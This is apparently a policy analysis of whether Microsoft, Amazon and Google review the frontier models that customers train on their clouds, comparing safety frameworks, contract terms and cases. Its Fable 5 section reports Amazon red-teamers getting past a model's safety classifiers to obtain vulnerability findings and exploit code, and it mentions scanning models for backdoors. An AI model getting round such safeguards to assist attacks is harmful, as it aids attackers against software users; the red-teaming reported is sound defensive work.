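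*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon was retiring Nova Premier, along with most of the Nova family, to concentrate on a single frontier model. In December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which it calls a frontier model (Amazon, 2026), so its framework seems to cover Ergo. Ergo's weights are open, so anyone can download them. Amazon can't recall the copies, which effectively makes the decision to release its last chance to withhold anything. Amazon advertises that customers can customize Ergo with their own data, but its framework doesn't include a review of the resulting models.

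Ergo's results also suggest that a framework that covers only the models a cloud company develops can miss the most capable models in its data centers. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo completed about 65% of the tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed about 85%. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips. If Amazon applies its framework to Ergo and not to Claude, it reviews the weaker model, although Anthropic has its own framework for Claude.

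An appendix to the Amazon document covers customers indirectly. It describes the general security of Amazon's cloud, including guarded buildings, encrypted storage, and a chip-level system called Nitro that is meant to prevent Amazon's own staff from seeing what runs on a machine. Customers who train models on that cloud benefit from much of this. The appendix also mentions teams that detect "abusive and fraudulent behavior" on the cloud and can block or remove the people responsible. This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to describing supervision of customers, but it concerns misuse of the cloud service and involves no test of what a customer's model can do.

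### Google and "other Google models"

Google updates its framework more often than Microsoft or Amazon. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was published on April 17, after versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. It is the first version with a glossary, which gives the clearest evidence of scope. The glossary defines frontier AI models as general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities that "near or exceed those of other Google models".

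The word "other" implies that the model in question is also Google's. A Claude model trained on Google's chips might well match or beat every Gemini model, but it wouldn't be a Google model. The definition also compares the model only with Google's own range, so Google's best model would still count as frontier if Google fell behind its competitors. That is a sensible precaution for a developer, but it would work badly as a test for customers, because whether a customer's model counted as frontier would depend on how good Google's latest model was.

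Google carries out a full assessment mainly before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The assessment covers four areas: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment (models that might act against their developers' intentions). For a later version of the same model, Google first checks whether it has gained significant abilities, usually after a round of post-training. Google repeats the full assessment only if the gain could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

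Google's framework defines two kinds of capability level. Critical capability levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Tracked capability levels, added in version 3.1, are lower and mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Because a model might cross a critical level between assessments, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below it. When a model reaches that threshold, Google analyzes how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response.

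Part of this method depends on Google being the developer. To judge whether a model can speed up AI research, Google may look at how much its own research has accelerated, in addition to running tests. Google has good information about its own researchers but knows very little about a customer's, and the customer would have strong commercial reasons not to share more.

At Google, an unnamed "governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities internally, but it doesn't publish who holds them. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, found that the updated frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lack "clear decision authority". Customers asked to accept Google's judgment on their training runs would presumably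 want to know who is responsible for it.

Google also makes an argument that is relevant to its customers, although it doesn't mention them. It writes that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless they are applied broadly to models that reach critical capabilities. These safeguards would work "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For example, if Google guards the weights of a dangerous model but another company leaves an equally dangerous one poorly protected, a thief will go after the second, and Google's efforts will have made the public hardly any safer.

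This is a good reason for Google to care about the models that other companies train in its data centers. It can't set security standards for the whole field, but it could set them for customers that rent its chips, and it already protects the buildings and the network. The framework instead lets Google consider how well others protect models with similar capabilities when it decides how much protection its own model needs. Google may also conclude that a release adds little risk if another company's equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards. A customer's model can therefore affect how strictly Google treats Gemini, but the framework places no requirements on the customer.

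Microsoft and Amazon also use baselines of this kind. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models with other public tools. This comparison makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model that adds nothing new would protect nobody. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others.

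### What each company promises to stop

At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below their thresholds. Their frameworks differ greatly in how fully they apply that promise to development.

Microsoft's framework is the most complete, since it commits the company to pausing both development and deployment, though only as a last resort. Microsoft first tries to reduce the risk with safeguards, and the framework doesn't require it to stop training in the meantime. When a pause would come depends on how quickly Microsoft concludes that its safeguards won't be enough.

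Amazon's framework restricts deployment but does not commit the company to interrupting training. If a model crosses a threshold and Amazon can't adequately reduce the risk, it "will not deploy the model until" it has found further safeguards. Krishna and colleagues similarly describe the consequences in their Nova Premier report as additional safeguards or a pause in deployment. Amazon has taken a similar position in public. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that Amazon wants AI labs to finish testing a model and make sure it is safe before they release it, but has not asked the industry to slow down.

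Google's position is between the two. It sets conditions for "further development or deployment" of a model that reaches a threshold, mainly adequate deployment safeguards and adequate security for the weights. The deployment safeguards are necessary only for external deployment and, in the category of AI research and misalignment, for high-risk internal use. Of these two conditions, only security applies to further development, so in principle weak security could stop a Google model's training. But Google can accept less than its recommended level of security if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. METR's December 2025 comparison, which predates version 3.1, counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting development.

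Concentrating on deployment makes more sense for misuse by outsiders than for dangers that arise inside the lab. A model that is still in training can't help an outsider build a weapon unless someone steals it, and later training may make it safer. Stopping a run is also expensive, and the evidence from a half-trained model may be poor. But Amazon's third threshold is about models that automate AI research, and a developer could use such a model intensively without releasing it. When Amazon is specific about deployment, it mostly means public release. Google handles this better because its rules for AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk uses by its own staff.

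Suppose each host wrote its own rules into its customer contracts, and the half-trained model of the lab in the earlier example turned out to help novices work toward a biological weapon.

Under Microsoft's rules, the lab would have to look for safeguards and pause the training if it concluded that none would be enough. Amazon's rules would let the lab finish the run, keep the weights and use the model internally, as long as it didn't release the model without safeguards. Google's rules would let the lab continue as long as the weights were secure enough. Much of that security would be Google's own responsibility, so the lab might have to stop because of Google's failure rather than its own.

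Applying Amazon's or Google's framework to customers would therefore rarely stop a training run. It could still delay a release, but the host has less control then, because a lab that has the weights can move them to another company's data centers and offer the model from there, unless the contract restricts what it does elsewhere. A host has the most direct control over a model during training on its machines, and only Microsoft has made a general promise to pause that would apply then.

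### The frameworks side by side

Like the three hyperscalers, the signatories G42 and Nvidia, a chip designer, both develop models and supply computing to others, so they had the same reason to think about customers' training. METR lists both among the twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy. It describes the policies in general as commitments by developers to test models against capability thresholds, which doesn't show whether either company has extended its policy to customers' training runs.

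| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | February 2026 | February 2025, still in use in January 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Models covered | Its own frontier models, and others' models that it fine-tunes heavily | Frontier models "developed by Amazon" | Frontier models measured against "other Google models" |
| Main trigger | A frontier AI law covers the model, or fine-tuning exceeds a third of the base model's compute | Training, deployment or major update of a frontier model | First external deployment, or a later version with material new abilities |
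| Review | Screening on general benchmarks, then tests for specific dangers | Tests of maximum capability, then of safeguards | Early warning tests, then an assessment of the remaining risk |
| Who decides | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Senior leadership | An unnamed governance function |
| What the company promises to halt | Development and deployment | Deployment | Deployment, and further development if security is inadequate |
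| Review of a customer's training run | None | None | None |

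## When cloud companies do review other developers' models

Microsoft and Amazon have reviewed frontier models built by other companies because they were selling those models or building them into products. Their safety frameworks didn't require these reviews, apart from Microsoft's rule for models that it heavily fine-tunes itself. In each documented case, the cloud company examined a finished model, its safeguards, or how people were using it. None of these cases involved testing a customer's model during a training run.

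These reviews are still useful evidence on whether a host could review training, because the host would face some of the same problems. It would need access to another company's model and a way to settle disagreements with the developer.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before release. OpenAI was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so Microsoft was both a reviewer and the host. Microsoft described the board in a 2023 submission to the British government's AI Safety Summit.

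The two companies jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into another product. For each review, staff wrote detailed records of how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The records covered adversarial tests and, where appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. The review also included "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. The board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

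Microsoft then carried out a second review alone, of the model as it would work inside a product. For Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran partly on GPT-4, Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed the underlying model together. Specialists from several fields then red-teamed the whole application in repeated rounds before a limited preview. At this stage Microsoft could add its own protections, such as filters on the answers and a cap on conversation length.

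Under the Seoul commitments, a host and a customer lab may set different thresholds. The board avoided this problem because Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on common ones, at least for deciding when a model needed a review. Relying on written records would also suit a host, because it could judge a lab's safety work without holding the weights or repeating every test. But the verdict depends heavily on which tests the developer ran and how fully it reported them.

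Microsoft described its role in training much more loosely. It said it would "collaborate closely with OpenAI" while OpenAI developed models on Azure, and it referred readers to OpenAI's own submission for details of how OpenAI managed risk. Microsoft mentioned the thresholds and the board only when discussing deployment. The collaboration may well have included conversations about safety during training, but Microsoft didn't mention any right to inspect a checkpoint or pause a run.

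The board's power to block releases is also unclear. Microsoft didn't explain how the board reached decisions, or whether Microsoft's members could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model through its own service. Microsoft could presumably have kept GPT-4 out of Bing, since it made the final decision on its own products.

The submission is three years old, and the companies have since changed their partnership, most recently in April 2026. It is therefore not evidence that the board still reviews OpenAI's models. OpenAI now also rents computers from Oracle and Amazon, which were not part of the arrangement.

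### Checks before a model enters a catalogue

A cloud company can also review a model before adding it to its catalogue. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware, backdoors* summarizes a post that Microsoft published in March 2025 about the catalogue it now calls Microsoft Foundry. Before releasing its "highest-visibility models" there, Microsoft looks for four things:

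- malicious code hidden in the model's files
- security flaws that an attacker could use
- backdoors, such as code that makes unexpected network connections
- signs that someone has tampered with the model's layers or other components

These checks treat a model like any other software from an outside supplier. They could catch a file that attacks the computer running it, but they reveal almost nothing about the dangers that a safety framework covers. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might pass all four, because that ability comes from ordinary weights in a clean file.

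Microsoft went further with R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Before listing R1, Microsoft carried out red teaming, safety evaluations, automated tests of the model's behavior and security reviews. This is closer to what Microsoft's framework requires for its own models. But VPNCentral's summary gives no results or pass mark, so it's hard to tell what would have counted as failing.

Microsoft chooses which models to list in its catalogue, so it could presumably have refused to list R1. That would have kept the model off one service, but anyone could still have downloaded the weights, which DeepSeek had already released.

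Listing a model doesn't guarantee that it is safe, either. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action, and it tells customers to decide for themselves whether they trust a model's developer. Microsoft can also add protections to a model instead of rejecting it. When it hosted Meta's Llama 2, it turned on its own content filter by default. A host can add a filter whenever it runs the model for its customers, but on a rented training cluster the lab runs the model, so the host has nowhere to put one.

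### Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Amazon offered it on Bedrock the same day. Two days later, Amazon warned the US government about the model, and by the following night nobody could use it. Amazon's findings about its customer's model led to the model's removal from the market, although Amazon did not remove it itself.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work, while Fable 5 was for everyone. Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Testing Fable 5 therefore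 mostly meant checking whether these safeguards worked.

Amazon's researchers found a way around them and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, to share its findings, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter himself (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

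On Friday afternoon, officials told Anthropic that it had 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. That evening the government imposed export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It also asked Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, to revoke access on Bedrock.

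#### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic later repeated the tests on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. But a person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

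Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but its comparison is specific enough for others to repeat. If the comparison is right, the result probably wouldn't have crossed the cyberattack threshold in Amazon's own safety framework, which counts only abilities that add materially to what other public tools offer. Amazon may have held Anthropic's model to a stricter test than its own models, or it may have passed on its findings without judging them against any threshold. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* notes that Amazon also did not confirm to the press that it had tested the model.

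Amazon could presumably have removed Fable 5 from Bedrock on its own, but the model would still have been available through Anthropic's own service and other clouds. The government's order applied to all of them, so Amazon's warning had a much larger effect than removing the model from Bedrock would have had.

The episode also weakens the case that hosts will stay quiet to protect their investments. Amazon had invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald, and Anthropic was one of its largest cloud customers. Amazon still gave the government a report that could, and did, interrupt sales of Anthropic's newest product. This is only one case, though, and vulnerabilities that attackers find with Fable 5 could harm Amazon and its cloud customers directly. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model would threaten them less immediately.

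#### How the model came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to its own services on July 1.

After Anthropic's statement of June 30, AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, announced in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model would return to Bedrock the next day. She wrote that Amazon's AI Red Team "has worked with Anthropic to further improve Fable's protections". She judged that the model now offered much stronger reasoning "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities". This resembles the test in Amazon's framework, but Herzog didn't mention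 the framework or any threshold.

The dispute led Anthropic to begin drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for scoring how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things.

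All three hyperscalers are thus helping to write rules for judging other developers' models as well as their own. But the rules would apply to models that already have safeguards and users. A model partway through pretraining has neither, and its developer can get dangerous answers from it without a jailbreak.

### Amazon staff and customers' prompts

Amazon also reviews its customers' use of Fable 5, because Anthropic requires it to. With earlier models on Bedrock, prompts and answers stayed inside AWS and the developer never saw them. When Fable 5 launched, customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to pass both to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30 days' retention on every platform that offered these models. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only as a pattern across many conversations.

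AWS gave customers conflicting information about whether their data would stay within AWS. It warned in its launch post that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary", but told them in a shorter notice the same day that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure".

Customers objected quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German user who called the rule a "deal breaker". Another user, who had an agreement with AWS covering patient records, asked whether Anthropic would sign one too. Chris Farris, a security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value was that it "sat as the neutral place between companies and model providers". He also criticized AWS for giving security teams no warning.

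AWS first responded by recommending that customers use Fable 5 in separate projects and keep the rest of their work under settings that retain no data. By September 1, 2026, when it made Fable 5.1 available, AWS required customers to choose a different setting, "aws_review", under which the data stays inside AWS and Amazon's own staff carry out the human review. AWS's current documentation, *Data retention*, calls the older setting "legacy" and states that Bedrock doesn't share content with developers today. It doesn't describe the change as an answer to AWS's critics, but the change does meet their main objection.

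AWS now keeps all prompts to and answers from Fable 5 and its successors for up to 30 days. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems search this traffic for abuse, and Amazon staff may read what a classifier flags. The data retention page allows human review of any request, flagged or not. AWS can suspend customers who break the rules or don't answer its questions.

How closely AWS monitors a model's use depends largely on what the model's developer asks for. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic and checks it automatically, while for Claude Opus 4.8 it keeps no traffic. AWS says some developers demand human review "as a condition of access to their models". If AWS refused, it would probably lose the right to sell Fable 5.

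Anthropic sets the requirement, and Amazon carries it out to sell the model, which is almost the reverse of a host supervising its customer. Still, the arrangement shows that a contract can give a cloud company a safety duty involving another developer's model, and that the company will hire or assign people to do the work.

It also shows how strongly customers resist letting outsiders see their work. Some large customers have already obtained an exemption from Amazon's review. Those who qualify for a program called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use Fable 5 and 5.1 internally with no data retention until the end of 2026. AWS also promised that later in 2026 they would be able to keep the data in their own accounts, encrypted with their own keys and checked only by software. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November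 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A frontier lab's checkpoints are far more valuable than most companies' prompts, so a lab would probably resist a host's inspection at least as strongly.

### From reviewing a release to reviewing training

| Review | What the host examined | Stage | Standard | Could the host refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Written records of risks and tests | Before release | Review thresholds agreed with OpenAI | Probably for Microsoft's products; unclear for OpenAI's |
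| Microsoft's catalogue | Model files, and the behavior of DeepSeek R1 | Before listing | Security scans; for R1, safety tests too | Yes, for its own catalogue |
| Amazon's tests of Fable 5 | Safeguards against cyberattacks | Reported two days after release; further work before the relaunch | No significant new help for attackers, as Herzog put it at the relaunch | Probably for Bedrock; the government stopped access everywhere |
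| "aws_review" on Bedrock | Customers' prompts and answers | During use | Terms of Anthropic and AWS | It can suspend users, but must offer review to sell the model |

A lack of technical skill is probably not the main obstacle to reviewing a customer's training. Amazon's researchers found a gap in the safeguards of one of the world's most capable models and reported it within two days of the launch. They may have had a head start, because AWS was in the group that Anthropic had given early access to Mythos models. Researchers who can do this could also run useful tests on a customer's checkpoint.

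Getting access to a checkpoint from a customer's training run would be harder. Amazon's researchers could prompt Fable 5 because Anthropic had offered it to the public, and Microsoft could test R1 because DeepSeek had released the weights. OpenAI took part in the joint board as Microsoft's partner, and Microsoft was going to use OpenAI's models. A checkpoint is available only inside the lab's own systems, and the lab has little to gain by sharing it. If the lab plans to sell the finished model through its own service, the host can't pressure it by threatening to leave the model out of a catalogue.

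A review before release can still affect training indirectly. A lab that expects Amazon or Microsoft to test its model before selling it has a reason to look for problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. Anthropic's new classifier also required further training, though of a separate safety system rather than Fable 5 itself. The incentive to find problems early is much weaker for a model the lab intends to use only internally.

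The host would also need the power to act on a bad result, which is a harder problem. When Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5, the government stepped in within a day, and there was a public product for it to restrict. If they had disagreed about a checkpoint, Amazon would have needed either a right to pause the run or Anthropic's agreement to pause it. The Deployment Safety Board would have been the easiest place to create such a right, since Microsoft and OpenAI already shared thresholds and safety records there, but Microsoft's description of the board includes no such power.

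## What cloud contracts say about customers' training

Cloud companies' contracts give them some power over customers' training, whatever their safety frameworks cover. The standard terms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google forbid illegal uses, and all three companies can suspend or drop a customer. But Amazon's and Microsoft's terms for reserving AI chips don't require anyone to test a general-purpose model for severe risks, and the two companies' contracts give them little scope to examine such a model themselves.

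These standard terms are better evidence of how a cloud company could treat a startup than of how it could treat OpenAI or Anthropic, which negotiate their own contracts. The standard terms also differ depending on whether a customer rents machines or uses the cloud company's ready-made AI:

| | AWS, rented machines | Azure, rented machines | The hosts' own AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training a dangerous model | Only for a forbidden purpose, such as a crime | Only for a forbidden purpose, such as a crime | Wider bans on harmful use |
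| Duty to disclose a large run | None, but AWS can request information to check compliance | None | Customers must state their intended uses, on request at AWS and when registering for some Microsoft services |
| Host's power to investigate | Suspected violations, with limits on opening files | Compliance checks on 30 days' notice | Automated checks for abuse, and sometimes review by staff |
| Host's power to suspend | Immediate, on several grounds | As far as necessary, usually after notice | Similar, with extra grounds |

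### Harmful purposes and dangerous abilities

An acceptable use policy is the part of a cloud contract that lists what customers may not do with the service. AWS (2021) bans illegal activity, attacks on computer systems, and using its services to encourage "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm". AWS last updated the policy in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it doesn't mention AI. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, its general terms for cloud products, similarly bans breaking the law, violating other people's rights, distributing malware and trying to break into computers. Google Cloud's policy, as it stood in 2025, had much the same bans.

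These rules could cover training. If a group rented chips to train a model to help it make a nerve agent for an attack, it would be using the service for a crime, and any of the three companies could cut off its access.

By contrast, a lab that trains a general-purpose model has a lawful purpose. If its half-trained model turns out to help novices work toward a biological weapon, the lab probably hasn't broken any of these rules by training it, and none of them required the lab to run the test that revealed the problem. A ban on harmful use depends on what the customer does or intends, while a safety framework is mainly about what the model can do.

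Microsoft comes closest to requiring a safety assessment when it warns, in a clause on "High-Risk Use", that a customer "must consider whether its specific use of these technologies is safe". But the clause is about accidents that could follow if Microsoft's own service failed, for example during an outage at a hospital, and not about the danger that a model works perfectly and helps someone build a weapon.

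Cloud companies sometimes ban a particular kind of computing. AWS and Microsoft forbid customers to mine cryptocurrency, although mining is legal in many countries. Like training, mining can keep many chips busy for weeks. AWS's general terms, which include its mining ban, have no similar rule for very large training runs, and neither do Microsoft's.

Both companies also restrict training on material generated by their AI services, apparently for commercial reasons. AWS (2026) generally forbids customers in its Service Terms to use its AI services to generate material for the express purpose of training another model. Microsoft has a similar ban for models that would do much the same job as its own AI services. These clauses make it harder to copy the companies' models cheaply, but a lab could obey them and still train a dangerous model.

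### Stricter rules for the host's own AI

AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) applies to AI and machine learning services "that we provide", including other developers' models. It bars customers from using these services for purposes such as deliberate disinformation or letting a weapon kill without human control. If customers use the services for decisions about matters such as medical care or hiring, they must assess the risks and add safeguards. Customers must also tell AWS how they intend to use the services if it asks.

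A rented cluster probably falls outside this policy. The policy doesn't list the services it covers, but the list of "AI Services" in AWS's Service Terms includes Bedrock and the Nova models and leaves out EC2, the service through which AWS rents out machines. Even if the policy did cover a training cluster, it would not require testing whether a new model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

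Microsoft has a stricter code of conduct for customers of its AI services. The April 2025 version bans any use that "can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society" and requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously". SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that since June 2026 the code has covered every model customers deploy through Foundry, including other developers' models. But the testing rule is for applications built with Microsoft's AI services, so it doesn't cover a lab that rents machines and brings its own training software.

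The position is less clear for Azure Machine Learning, a managed service for training models. In June, Microsoft also created a broad category, "Microsoft Azure AI Services", meant to include all Azure services that incorporate AI. The category might include a managed training service, but probably not bare machines.

Microsoft has something close to a know-your-customer check for a few products, which it calls Limited Access Services. Its Azure terms require customers of these products to register, state their intended uses and keep to them. Microsoft can later ask a customer to confirm that the information is still correct, and the customer has ten business days to reply. If the customer departs from what it registered, Microsoft can cut off access without advance notice. The list includes custom synthetic voices, face recognition and certain Foundry models, but not AI chips, so under the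 standard terms a customer can reserve a cluster without saying what it will train.

Both hosts let customers reserve machines in "Capacity Blocks". Microsoft's blocks last from one day to six months, and the customer pays in full upfront. The terms cover payment, refunds and what happens when the time runs out. AWS also forbids customers from reselling a block or buying one through a third party, and it can cancel a purchase if it suspects resale. This rule presumably has a commercial purpose, but it would also help a host that wanted to know who was actually using its chips.

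### What the host may look at

AWS may investigate any suspected violation of its acceptable use policy. Customers also agree to provide any information "or other materials" about their content that AWS reasonably requests to check whether they are following the contract. A model checkpoint could arguably count. But the contract sets no safety standard for a customer's model, so AWS would struggle to justify requesting a checkpoint just to test the model's capabilities.

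AWS can't freely inspect customers' files either. In its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to run the service or obey the law. A model's weights almost certainly count as content. Claude Fable 5 was already on sale when Amazon's researchers tested it and warned the US government about it. If it had been an unreleased checkpoint in a customer's AWS account, the standard agreement would have barred the researchers from running the same tests without the customer's permission.

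Data about how a customer uses the machines has less protection. An older AWS agreement, which a customer disclosed in a US securities filing, allowed AWS to process "Service Attributes" (account data such as usage statistics) to investigate fraud, abuse or breaches of the agreement. A cloud company with this right could study how a customer uses its machines without reading the customer's files, but this wouldn't reveal whether a model was dangerous.

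Microsoft's right to audit customers looks stronger, but it seems to be mainly about software licenses, since a customer who fails an audit must buy the licenses it lacks. Under its standard customer agreement, Microsoft can check a customer's compliance on 30 days' notice. It can appoint an independent auditor, bound to secrecy, who may request documents and access to systems that run Microsoft's products. A cluster that took twelve days to reach 10^26 FLOP could start and finish a frontier run within the notice period. Still, an independent auditor would be one way to protect a lab's secrets during a safety review.

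Microsoft has a limited right to test some customers' products. If a customer sells a product that competes with a Microsoft service and publishes a comparison of the two, it must give Microsoft access to its product on request so that Microsoft can run its own benchmarks. AI labs often publish such comparisons. But the clause is about competing products, so it probably doesn't cover a model still in training.

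In its standard terms, AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or data about that customer's usage, to compete with the customer's products. This partly addresses Anthropic's concern that its cloud suppliers could learn things that help them compete with it. Such a promise would matter more if the host were also examining checkpoints.

### Suspension and termination

A cloud company has much more power to stop serving a customer than to inspect its work. AWS can suspend a customer immediately after giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or "any third party". A model that is very good at breaking into computers might pose such a risk even if its developer has done nothing illegal. AWS would have a better case for suspension if the developer let the model act on the internet or guarded its weights badly than if the model was merely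 capable of attacks.

AWS can also end the standard agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The customer then normally has another 30 days to retrieve its files, if it has paid its bills. Ending the agreement this way would be a weak response to a dangerous model, because the lab could finish a short run and take the weights elsewhere. AWS can terminate immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities", which suggests an informal request might be enough. In that case, AWS doesn't promise the customer any time to retrieve its files.

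Microsoft commits to suspending service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to giving reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. Google's standard terms in 2025 gave customers 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy before a suspension, except in emergencies. Google could also end the agreement for its own convenience on 30 days' notice.

A mistaken suspension would cost AWS fairly little under the standard agreement. The customer still owes any charges incurred during the suspension, and AWS isn't liable for lost profits or unavailable service. The bigger cost would probably be losing the customer. Competition law may also limit termination, since a dominant cloud company that cut off a rival AI lab without a good reason could face a claim that it abused its position.

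All these clauses allow the host to act but don't require it to. If AWS learned of a dangerous training run and did nothing, it wouldn't be in breach of its contract with the customer.

AWS can change its standard agreement at any time by posting a new version. It could therefore add a rule on frontier training without negotiating with customers on that agreement. Microsoft's terms generally stay fixed during a subscription, so a new rule would take effect when a customer renewed.

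### Why shared responsibility discourages review

These contracts reflect a principle called shared responsibility, under which the cloud company is responsible for the buildings, machines and network, and the customer for what it runs on them. AWS makes customers responsible for their content and, unless AWS is at fault, for everything that happens under their accounts. If a third party brings a claim over a customer's use of the service, the customer must defend AWS and cover its losses. In an agreement for Azure customers, Microsoft says it "does not and will not assume any obligations with respect to Customer Data" beyond those in the contract or the law.

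This arrangement makes sense for most customers. A bank knows which of its records are confidential and who should see them, and it wouldn't want Amazon's staff reading them to find out. The same arrangement makes a lab responsible for its own frontier model. The host may feel legally safer not testing its customers' models, because testing them might also make it partly to blame for what they do. If it approved a model that later helped someone carry out an attack, the victims could argue that it should have noticed the danger.

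But shared responsibility doesn't rule out a review. A host could review a lab's training and still leave the lab responsible for the model, as long as the contract made this clear. Microsoft already does something similar when it scans some of the models in its catalogue for malicious code but leaves customers to decide whether they trust the developer.

### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

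In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms against a powerful customer. The Guardian had reported on August 6 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened an inquiry and said its standard terms prohibited such use.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the result on September 25. He said the company had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the customer's content. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity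 work for Israel.

The case shows that a host can investigate a customer and stop part of its service without opening its files. Microsoft also seems to have interpreted its rules broadly. Its current acceptable use policy doesn't mention surveillance, although the code of conduct for its AI services does. If a customer was training a dangerous model, a host could perhaps interpret a general ban on violating others' rights just as broadly.

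Microsoft depended heavily on outsiders for information, though. In May 2025 it had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that the ministry was breaking Microsoft's terms. It reopened the matter only after the newspaper's report, and Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft couldn't obtain because of its privacy commitments. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft disabled anything. A lab that expected a suspension could also move its checkpoints.

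The records Microsoft used, such as storage bills and emails, would also be less helpful in a case about training. They can support an allegation about how a customer is using a service. For a training run, they might show that a lab was using a very large number of chips, but they wouldn't show whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

### What the largest labs negotiate

Large labs negotiate their contracts individually, and the contracts are mostly unpublished, so they could include safety clauses that outsiders don't know about. They could also give the host fewer rights than the standard terms do.

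AWS's standard agreement lets a customer leave for any reason, but Anthropic's share prospectus shows that Anthropic is committed to minimum payments for years. Anthropic is unlikely to have accepted such a long obligation if Amazon could end the contract on 30 days' notice. If the suppliers are bound as tightly as Anthropic is, Amazon may find it harder to cut off Anthropic than to cut off a startup.

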